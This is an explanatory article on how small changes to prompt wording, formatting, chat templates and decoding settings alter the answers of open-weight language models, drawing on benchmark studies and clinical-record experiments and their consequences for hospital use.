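# How small changes to instructions and prompt format alter the answers of open-weight language models, and what this means for clinical use

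## How a prompt reaches an open-weight model, and how a small change can alter the answer

A language model is a program that continues text, and the text it receives is called the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the model's output when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter to the task. A model may answer the same medical question differently after someone rewords the instruction, asks it to reply as a physician, or removes a colon. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, that small changes in wording or structure can greatly affect output quality.

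The problem most directly affects hospitals that run a model themselves, because their own staff write the instructions and choose the settings. These hospitals use open-weight language models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and run the model locally. The OECD's *AI openness* explains that the common label "open-source" is imprecise because a developer can release the parameters but withhold the training data or the code. By the OECD's count, more than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight.

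### Why hospitals run their own models

Hospitals that run an open-weight model on their own server usually do so for privacy, because the model can read a patient's record without the record leaving the building. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reported a case without this safeguard, in which a physician at a US healthcare organisation typed details from over 100 patients' records into an AI decision-support tool. The organisation cut off access to the tool when it found out.

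A downloaded model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it, whereas a vendor can update or retire a model it hosts. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) list as a risk that nobody can recall open-weight models after release. This also helps hospitals, because the version they tested remains available.

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, uses such a system daily. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant that opens inside the hospital's record software and runs on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it more widely to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. About 37% of these were searches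 for specific information, 27% were requests for summaries, 21% were about writing notes and 11% were for clinical decision support. The study measured adoption but not clinical outcomes.

During the pilot, radiotherapy clinicians developed prompts that suited them and shared them informally, so wording already depended on local habit. In routine use, staff rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies. With so little feedback, a hospital would struggle to learn that one wording works worse than another.

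Whether a local model is cheaper depends on its size. Griot and colleagues consider the $400,000 Brussels server out of reach for most hospitals, but they estimate that hardware for smaller models costs under $50,000. At the low end, Hariprasad (2026) ran models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on an ordinary consumer processor in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*. Developers also make medical models for local use. Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026, and *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices.

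### The path of one request

Suppose a physician asks a local model which of four next steps, labelled A to D, suits a patient with chest pain. Before the question, the model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever deployed it, such as "You assist hospital physicians. Answer with one letter." The software may add more text. In Brussels, it inserts the date, the clinician's name and role, and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions and medications, followed by up to 20 documents from the record within a limit of 50,000 characters.

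The software then joins these pieces with a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate system, user and model text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of models, explains that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens, and only the markers show where one speaker stops and another starts. The markers differ between model families, and sometimes within a family. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share the same base model but need different markers. According to the guide, these models would have "drastically worse performance" with the wrong ones.

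A template can also change where an instruction appears without changing its wording. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* covers earlier Gemma models, which have no place for a system prompt, so the deployer has to put the standing instruction inside the first user message. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a separate system turn and a marker that, when placed in that turn, makes the model write out its reasoning before the answer. A hospital that upgrades from an older Gemma model to Gemma 4 may therefore send a different prompt even if it keeps its system prompt word for word.

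Next, the software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. Spaces and capitals affect which tokens result. In many models' vocabularies, the letter A is a different token when a space precedes it, so a difference that a physician would not notice on the screen changes the model's input.

The model uses the whole sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Any token in the prompt can shift any score, and no step in this calculation separates the medical facts from the punctuation around them.

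Decoding is the choice of the next token from these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt returns the same text. At higher temperatures, it draws at random from the probabilities and sometimes picks a less probable token. The software then adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation, so one different word near the beginning of a long answer can change the rest of it.

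The last step is the parser, a small program that reads the answer out of the model's text. Hariprasad cut each reply off after 10 tokens, took the first standalone letter from A to D as the answer, and recorded replies without one as "UNKNOWN". Such a reply is an invalid output, meaning a response from which no permitted answer can be read. Simple parsing rules make predictable errors. This one would count a reply that began "A likely cause is" as option A, and a reply that began with an explanation would be cut off before it reached a letter. A change of wording can therefore alter the recorded answer even when the model's medical conclusion stays the same. Some experiments avoid the parser by comparing the probabilities of the option letters directly, a method known as option-token scoring.

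### Settings in the hands of the hospital

The vendor of a closed model fixes the template and the numerical precision, and often changes the version on its own schedule. The deployer of an open-weight model controls every part of this setup. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, the manual for a popular program that runs models locally, describes one short text file that names the model and can set the chat template, the system prompt and the temperature.

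When the deployer leaves a setting unspecified, the serving program uses its own default, and defaults vary between programs. Ollama's default temperature is 0.8. vLLM, the serving software used in Brussels, uses the sampling settings recommended by the model's creator where these exist, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*. The same model may therefore respond differently to the same prompt under the two programs. Ollama's default context window, the amount of text the model can take into account, is 2,048 tokens, according to its manual. A 50,000-character extract from a patient's record would far exceed that.

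Templates can also be missing or faulty. If someone imports a model into Ollama without a template, the program sends the user's text without the markers that a chat model needs. Even the developer's own template may have faults. A user on Hugging Face reported that the template shipped with Gemma 4 formatted earlier answers in a conversation in a way that did not appear in the model's training.

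The deployer also chooses whether to quantise the model, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware and runs faster. Parameters commonly take 16 bits each. The Brussels hospital uses 8, which shrinks a model of 235 billion parameters from about 470 gigabytes to about 235. Small local installations often use even fewer, and a guide hosted on Mintlify recommends a version with roughly 4 bits per parameter for most uses. Quantisation rounds the parameters, which slightly changes the model's scores and can change its answer.

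### A worked example

Say the model gives the four option letters scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four:

p(A) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.9 + e^0 + e^0) = 7.39 / 16.08 ≈ 46%

Now someone rewords the instruction, and the new wording happens to add 0.2 to the score of option B.

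| Option | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 46% | 2.0 | 42% |
| B | 1.9 | 42% | 2.1 | 47% |
| C | 0 | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| D | 0 | 6% | 0 | 6% |

At temperature 0, the answer switches from A to B even though the probabilities have barely moved. The physician sees only the letter and cannot tell how small the change was.

Whether the answer changes depends on how close the options' scores were before the rewording. If option A had started with a score of 4.0, it would have held about 86% of the probability, and the same rewording would have lowered that to about 84%, leaving the answer unchanged. Small changes are therefore likely to alter answers mostly on questions where no option is clearly ahead, and those may well include the cases on which a clinician wants help.

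Temperature adds a second source of change. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies the formula. At Ollama's default of 0.8, the original prompt gives option A about 49% and option B about 43%. If the software draws from these probabilities without further filtering, two runs of the same prompt will disagree more than half the time. Anyone comparing two wordings at such a setting must first measure the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

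### Four kinds of change

Experiments on prompt sensitivity alter different parts of the prompt, and their results are easy to confuse.

- **Formatting** is the layout: spaces, colons, capital letters, line breaks, the order of the answer options. In experiments with a tool named FormatSpread, such changes moved some models' accuracy by tens of percentage points.
- **Instruction wording or persona** is what the prompt tells the model to do and in what role, as when a system prompt adds "You are an experienced emergency physician."
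- **Answer format** is the form of the reply, for example a single letter, free text, or JSON, a structured format that other software can read.
- **The description of the patient** is the case itself, told in other words.

The patient's description needs the most care, because rewording it can add new information. "Crushing chest pain" and "chest discomfort" suggest different levels of urgency, so a model may be right to treat them differently. A fair test uses a meaning-preserving variant, which is a rewritten prompt that someone has checked to confirm that it keeps the same clinical facts and question.

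In practice the categories overlap. Hariprasad put each question in five styles: the original, a formal version in academic language, a simplified version in everyday language, a roleplay version that told the model to respond as a practising physician, and a bare version with minimal framing. The roleplay style changes the persona. The simplified style seems to rewrite the question as well, so a different answer could come from the new tone or from a lost clinical detail. Test software can help keep some of the layers separate. *Chat templates*, part of the manual for the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, describes the question layout, the chat template and the system instruction as separate settings, so a tester can vary one while holding the others fixed.

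All of these changes are innocent, unlike deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a document that the model will process. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. A physician who types "pt" for "patient" is not trying to cause a failure, so the relevant measure is instead how often ordinary variation changes the answer.

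### Exam benchmarks and measures

Much of the evidence comes from three public sets of questions. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance examinations. PubMedQA pairs a research question with the abstract of a scientific paper, and the model has to use the abstract to answer yes, no or maybe.

These sets are popular because they are free and easy to score. Griot and colleagues note that researchers dispute their relevance, and the conversations in Brussels are mostly searches and summaries, quite unlike an exam. The hospital still runs MedQA, along with its own tasks, before it updates a model. Developers also quote MedQA scores. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the small version of MedGemma 2 answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, against 69.1% for its predecessor. Such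 scores depend on the prompt, template and parser as well as the model.

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, can hide prompt sensitivity. If a new wording, tested on 100 cases, turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes, is 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so a rewording that raises every patient's score equally does not change it, even if many patients then cross the alarm threshold.

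Precision is the share of the model's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true items that it finds. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum. If a model marks 50 passages as patient names, 40 of them correctly, in records that contain 80 names, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

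On this measure, small models score very differently depending on the task. *Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Swiss hospital's test of six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French-language records. In a simple lookup task, Llama 3.1 reached an F1 of 99.8%. In finding information that identifies a patient, the best of the six reached a macro-F1 of 0.33 to 0.34, while an older kind of model trained for that one task scored 0.94. The six models received only instructions, without worked examples or further training, as they would when a hospital first used them.

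## Spaces, colons and capital letters: the FormatSpread experiments

Formatting is the easiest of these changes to study because a colon or a capital letter doesn't alter the facts of a question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much formatting alters the answers. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, differed by 76 percentage points between formats that mean the same to a human reader.

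That figure is an extreme, from a model that Meta released in 2023. Sclar and colleagues call the difference between the best and worst scores the spread. When they tried ten random formats on each task, the median spread was 7.5 points, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 set-up.

### Earlier findings on worked examples

In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question. Two years before FormatSpread, two groups found that the order of these examples could determine whether a model worked at all.

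In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. Reordering the same four examples raised accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, it labelled nearly 90% of the new reviews negative.

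Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures this bias and removes it. The tester replaces the review with a meaningless text such as "N/A" and records the probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, although an unbiased model would give 50%. The software then divides each later probability by its value for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative:

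positive: 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97  
negative: 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05

The calibrated answer is negative because the model rated this review as slightly less positive than a text with no content. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and still saw large differences after calibration. Good orders also failed to carry over to other models. One order gave the largest GPT-2 model an accuracy of 88.7% but gave the next size down 51.6%. The rankings of the orders on two sizes of GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. *Order Matters* (2025) still found it difficult to identify orders that work well everywhere.

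### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates many formats from a few parts. The basic unit is a field, made up of a label such as "Question", a separator such as a colon and a space, and the text itself. The grammar can change the separator, the capitalization of the label but not its wording, and the characters between fields. For answer options, it can also switch between letters, digits and Roman numerals, and change the brackets around them.

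Here is an invented question in two formats of this kind:

```
Question: Which vitamin prevents scurvy? A) Vitamin C B) Vitamin D Answer:
```

```
QUESTION- Which vitamin prevents scurvy?
1.	Vitamin C
2.	Vitamin D
ANSWER-
```

If the instruction mentions "option A", the software changes it to match the new numbering. Other rules exclude layouts that people would rarely write, such as a line break after each label when the fields share a line.

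### Searching for the best and worst format

This grammar produces too many formats to test in full. Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs for one task and one model. FormatSpread finds the best- and worst-scoring formats with fewer runs by treating the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler with a fixed number of coins has to divide them between trying new machines and playing those that have paid well. In FormatSpread, the machines are formats and the coins are test questions.

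For each format, the program keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows which accuracies are plausible given the results so far. If the task's original format scores 60%, every format starts from Beta(7.5, 5), whose mean is 7.5 / (7.5 + 5) = 0.6. The program draws one random value from each curve and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions. It then adds the number of right answers to the first parameter of that format's distribution and the number of wrong answers to the second. A format that gets 15 of 20 questions right moves to Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 0.69.

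Weak formats seldom produce the highest draw, so the program soon stops testing them. After half the runs, it searches for the worst format by following the lowest draw instead, reusing its earlier results. With 51,200 runs over 320 formats, this method came within 1 point of the true spread on average. Dividing the same number of runs equally among the formats was off by 4 points.

### Results on the 2023 models

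Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 short classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection. In most experiments, they used a form of option-token scoring.

One task asks the model to sort passages about stereotypes into gender, profession, race and religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the two colons. Random guessing would score 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model systematically towards wrong labels, much like the biases that Zhao and colleagues found. When the researchers instead scored the text the model wrote, the format with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%. The better format therefore depended on the scoring method as well as the model.

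Changing only the separator, spacing or letter case moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under option-token scoring and in 24% under generated-text scoring. Separators and numbering styles had the clearest independent effects. Letter case could also have a large effect, depending on the rest of the format.

It is hard to improve a prompt format step by step. The researchers made two single edits in a row and checked whether both moved accuracy in the same direction. They did in about a third of cases, about as often as expected by chance. Someone who removes a colon and sees a better score therefore has no reason to expect a further gain from changing the spacing.

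### Size, examples and instruction tuning

Larger models were also sensitive to format. Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-70B at about 4 bits per parameter, as many local installations do, and searched 320 formats per task. The median spread was 17.1 points, a quarter of the tasks reached at least 29.2 points and the maximum was 87.6. These spreads can't be compared directly with those of the smaller models, because most of the other tests covered only ten formats and a search through more formats finds more extreme scores. Going from 10 to 20 formats would by itself raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

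GPT-3.5, a closed model, had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats. The researchers could not see its full probabilities, so they had to score its generated text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a later comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which more capable models were less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

Even with five worked examples instead of one, a quarter of the tasks still had a spread of at least 31 points on LLaMA-2-70B. The spread also remained substantial in Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of another open-weight model that had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes from later work that instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

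A format that suits one model may not suit another. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even between Falcon-7B and its tuned version, agreement was only 61%. This means the choice of format can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other ahead by at least 2 points. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a range of scores over several formats.

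The FormatSpread paper also says that people who build a system on top of a model can validly choose a single format that works well. A hospital is in this position, since its software can send every question in the same layout. But format performance transfers weakly between models, so the hospital should repeat the choice when it changes the model.

Some limits of the study matter for clinical use. The grammar includes separators that few people would type, such as a double colon. The researchers left out tasks with inputs longer than 2,000 characters, so the results are weak evidence of how format affects an assistant like the one in Brussels, which receives 50,000 characters of a patient's record. Most of the tasks also have a single correct label, unlike a request to summarise a record.

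### Has the spread shrunk in newer models?

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 show improvement under option-token scoring, but others still show large differences. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication. It varied the same format components on 52 tasks from the same family of datasets, with eight models of up to 9 billion parameters. It reports the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average and is less affected by one extreme format than the spread is. In the original study, the standard deviation was about 4 points for LLaMA-2-7B on the median task. The table gives the average standard deviation over tasks for the smallest and largest model of each newer family.

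| Model | Standard deviation, option-token scoring | Standard deviation, generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 points | 7 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 points | 16 points |

In the first column, the larger model in each family varies less than the smaller one, and all three larger models vary less than LLaMA-2-7B did. The comparison with LLaMA-2-7B is rough, because the 2023 figure covers 500 formats with one worked example and the newer figures cover ten formats with two. The larger models show no advantage in the second column, which is closer to clinical use because hospital software normally reads the text a model writes.

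Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made an even smaller change. They put worked examples before each question and varied only the character between examples, using 30 options such as a line break, a comma or a question mark. The table shows the spread on three public question sets: MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA.

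| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 points | 5.8 points | 29.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 points | 2.6 points | 40.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 points | 10.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 points | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |

The larger Llama model's scores varied slightly less than the smaller model's on two sets but much more on the third, where it scored 74.9% with exclamation marks and 35.0% with question marks. The standard deviations on MMLU, at 4 to 6 points, are not far from those of Seleznyov and colleagues. The extremes look worse than theirs, and a few characters that gave low scores account for much of the spread.

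A line break, the usual way to separate examples, works well for some models but not others. It was nearly the best option for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, but Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52.5% with it, against 65.0% with an exclamation mark. The set-up may have made the models more sensitive to formatting, because Su and colleagues aimed for a simple, consistent test rather than the highest scores. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

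The choice of character barely affected one small model in the same study. After ordinary fine-tuning on a public instruction dataset, Llama 3.2 3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU, whichever of the 30 characters was used.

The chat template can matter as much as punctuation. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compared plain text with each model's own chat format on the same 320 items, with identical wording and scoring. Qwen3-8B scored 94.7% with plain text and 58.1% in its own format, and Qwen3-4B fell from 87.2% to 59.1%. Llama 3.2 3B barely changed, at 82.5% and 81.6%. The Qwen3 drop is surprising because developers advise people to use the matching template. Part of the drop may be because these models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which a test that scores the options immediately doesn't allow.

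Training models to be less sensitive to the prompt has not eliminated the problem either. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with several methods designed for this purpose. With every method, the gap between the best and worst prompt remained at 40% to 57% of performance. Their prompts differed in wording as well as layout, and their main score measured how closely the output matched a reference text, so these percentages are not comparable with the spreads in accuracy above.

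*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) reports the widest differences between models. Mehta put questions from seven general test sets into five "wrappers", which set the layout of the prompt and the form of the reply, such as a bare answer or a JSON object. Averaged over the seven sets, the spread was 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, 22 for Mistral 7B, 55 for Gemma 2 9B and 76 for Phi-4.

Most of this came from invalid outputs. When Mehta asked Phi-4 for plain JSON, 85% of its replies began with a formatting mark that the parser did not expect. The parser could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also cut every reply off after 24 tokens, which left little room for an answer in the wrapper that asks for reasoning first. The low scores therefore reflect whether software can read a model's reply more than what the model knows. Qwen 2.5 72B followed nearly every format,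 so an open-weight model can be steady across these wrappers. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1 70B is almost as large and lost 40 points because of a punctuation mark.

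## Hospital records: the same task under different instructions

Hospital software can standardize the layout of a prompt, but clinicians will still word their requests differently. Two studies used real patient records to measure how much such changes affect models' answers. *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024) compared instructions that different clinicians wrote for the same tasks. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reworded a request for a diagnosis and changed the order of the test results.

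Both groups tested models from 2023, mostly Llama 2 and related models, so their figures are a poor guide to current models. Later tests on patient records found smaller effects but covered a narrower range of wordings.

### Instructions from twelve clinicians

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues hired 20 medical professionals, including physicians, surgeons, nurses and medical writers, from countries including the United States, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Each person read a description of the tasks, the expected outputs and an invented patient note, then wrote an instruction for every task. The researchers dropped people who did not finish or whose instructions missed the goal, which left 12 participants and removed the worst instructions before the test began. However, the participants never saw how a model responded, whereas a clinician at work could reword an instruction and try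 again.

The 16 tasks used archived hospital records. Ten were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a patient had asthma, misused alcohol or died in hospital. In the other six, the model had to extract items from a note, such as drugs or medical problems. Seven models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did every task without worked examples.

The set-up allowed only 2,048 tokens for the instruction, the note and the answer together, so the researchers split long notes into chunks. In the classification tasks, a note counted as positive if the model gave a positive answer for any chunk. This rule may have magnified small effects. Suppose a note has ten chunks, and a new wording raises the chance of a false alarm on each chunk from 5% to 10%. If the chunks are independent, the chance of a false alarm on the whole note rises much more:

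before: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%  
after: 1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 65%

### How far the scores moved

The gap between the best and worst instructions reached 0.6 AUROC in classification and 0.4 F1 in extraction. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, a model with a gap of 0.6 must have scored about 0.4 or less with its worst instruction, which is worse than guessing.

Most effects were smaller. The median standard deviation between instructions was about 0.075 AUROC across the 70 combinations of model and classification task, and about 0.05 F1 for extraction. Mistral 7B's performance at detecting diabetes hardly depended on the wording, with an average AUROC of 0.987 and a standard deviation of 0.011. Llama 2 13B had the largest standard deviation, 0.238, when classifying whether a patient was able to make decisions. That test set and four others had only 86 patients each, so chance may account for part of the variation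 there.

Invalid outputs cannot explain the spread in classification, because the researchers used option-token scoring on the first token of the reply, which gave every reply a score. The wording could still have affected this measure indirectly. If an instruction leads a model to begin with "The patient", the label probabilities at that position may be a poor guide to the answer it would go on to give. Clinicians would have seen that written answer, so the AUROC figures do not directly measure what they would have experienced.

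For extraction, the researchers scored the generated text itself and required an exact match. If the correct entry is "aspirin" and the model writes "aspirin 81 mg", the answer counts as wrong. Some instructions may have scored lower because they led the model to write longer phrases, even though it found the right drugs.

Experience with language models did not explain who wrote good instructions. Only about half of the writers beat the median instruction with any consistency, and some novices did better than experienced users. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues point out that the experienced writers had probably used larger commercial models, which may be less sensitive to wording.

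Some people's instructions worked well on most of the models. One clinician wrote instructions that ranked near the top on five classification tasks, while another's were usually near the bottom. In the FormatSpread experiments, a layout that worked well on one model was little better than a random choice on another. Good wording may carry over to a new model better than a good layout, although seven small models from the same period are weak evidence for this.

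### Clinical models against general ones

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether a model with medical training better handles the way clinicians write, comparing three clinical models with general counterparts of the same size. The table shows their published results, averaged over the ten classification tasks and the six extraction tasks. "SD" is the average standard deviation across the 12 instructions.

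| Model | Type | AUROC | SD | F1 | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | General | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Clinical Camel 13B | Clinical | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | General | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Asclepius 7B | Clinical | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Alpaca 7B | General | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Clinical | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
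| Mistral 7B | General, unpaired | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The general model had the higher average in two of the three pairs. The exception was Alpaca, which did little better than chance at classification. The researchers suggest that the clinical models learned from synthetic notes and other substitutes that lack the quirks of real records, such as undefined abbreviations and broken grammar.

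They also call the clinical models "especially brittle", but their figures only partly support this. Clinical Camel varied much more than Llama 2 13B in extraction, but not in classification. Asclepius varied less than its general-purpose counterpart on both kinds of task. MedAlpaca varied more than Alpaca in classification, but Alpaca was close to guessing under every instruction, which left it little room to vary.

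*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) also reports mixed results, with medical training neither consistently improving nor consistently reducing robustness in 16 open-weight models.

### Differences between patient groups

A change of wording can also affect some patients more than others. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined this for predictions of death in hospital by calculating AUROC separately for White and non-White patients and for women and men. They report results for Llama 2 7B and its clinical counterpart, Asclepius.

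| Model | Largest gap by race | Largest gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.21 AUROC | 0.16 AUROC |
| Asclepius 7B | 0.35 AUROC | 0.19 AUROC |

Both models tended to do worse for non-White patients. Llama 2 7B also did worse for women under every instruction, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. A hospital that chose an instruction by its overall score would miss such differences unless it also scored each group separately.

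The racial gaps are very uncertain because the test included only 49 non-White patients, against 111 White patients. The reliability of an AUROC also depends on the number of deaths, which is smaller still. If six of the 49 died, for example, a new wording that moved one of them from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom would lower the group's AUROC by about 0.17. The figures in the table are also the largest gaps found across 12 instructions, which favours extreme values.

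The results also do not identify a cause. The non-White group combined patients from many backgrounds, and earlier research had found that medical staff write differently about White and Black patients. The result justifies checking patient groups separately, but 0.35 is not a reliable estimate of the harm a wording could cause.

The patient's writing style can have a similar effect. *The Medium is the Message* reports that non-clinical changes to a text lowered models' accuracy and affected gender groups differently. According to MIT News, changes such as typos, extra white space and informal language made a model more likely to advise patients to manage their condition themselves. These experiments changed the patient's message, not the instruction, so a hospital could not prevent the problem by standardising its system prompt.

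### Rewording a request for a diagnosis

Hager and colleagues studied a harder task than finding a fact in a note. They gave models the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas).

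For the tests of wording, each model received the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports all at once. The researchers tested three general versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters: Chat, OASST and WizardLM. They used versions quantised to 4 bits so that each model fitted on a single graphics card, as a hospital might run it. They used greedy decoding, equivalent to temperature 0, so random sampling cannot explain the differences between prompts.

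The standard prompt asked for a "final diagnosis". For each change to that prompt, the table shows the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Main diagnosis" | 7.0 (Llama 2 Chat, diverticulitis) | 10.6 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |
| "Primary diagnosis" | 8.7 (Llama 2 Chat, pancreatitis) | 5.2 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |
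| No medical terms in the system prompt | 6.2 (WizardLM, diverticulitis) | 3.5 (OASST, pancreatitis) |
| Instructions removed | 5.1 (Llama 2 Chat, cholecystitis) | 16.0 (Llama 2 Chat, pancreatitis) |

The loss of 10.6 points corresponds to about 69 of the 648 patients with cholecystitis. This is a net figure, so the flip rate may have been higher.

The "main" and "primary" prompts, which Hager and colleagues present as minor changes, differ from the standard prompt by more than one word. In the full prompts, printed in the supplement to *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, the standard version tells the model to give "a final diagnosis of the most severe pathology" and then asks for the "most likely" one. The "main" and "primary" versions leave out both phrases. When a patient has both gallstones and an inflamed pancreas, the most severe problem might not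 be the main one, so part of the change in accuracy could be a reasonable response to a different question.

The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers accepted many synonyms, such as "infected gallbladder" for cholecystitis, but "gallstones" alone did not count because it does not mention inflammation. Meditron, a medical model, failed on cholecystitis largely because it kept answering "gallstones". If rewording the instructions makes a model use the looser term more often, its accuracy falls even if it interprets the case in much the same way.

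### The order of the test results

Hager and colleagues then kept the wording fixed and presented the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in all six possible orders, always after the patient's history. The largest difference between the best and worst order was 18.0 points for Llama 2 Chat (on pancreatitis), 7.9 for OASST and 5.4 for WizardLM (both on cholecystitis).

Llama 2 Chat's results show where the 18 points came from. The table gives its accuracy in percent for each condition.

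| Order | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, laboratory, imaging (standard) | 95.1 | 48.1 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| Laboratory, physical, imaging | 94.9 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| Laboratory, imaging, physical | 95.6 | 46.8 | 41.6 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Imaging, laboratory, physical | 95.7 | 39.0 | 45.9 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| Physical, imaging, laboratory | 95.4 | 41.1 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
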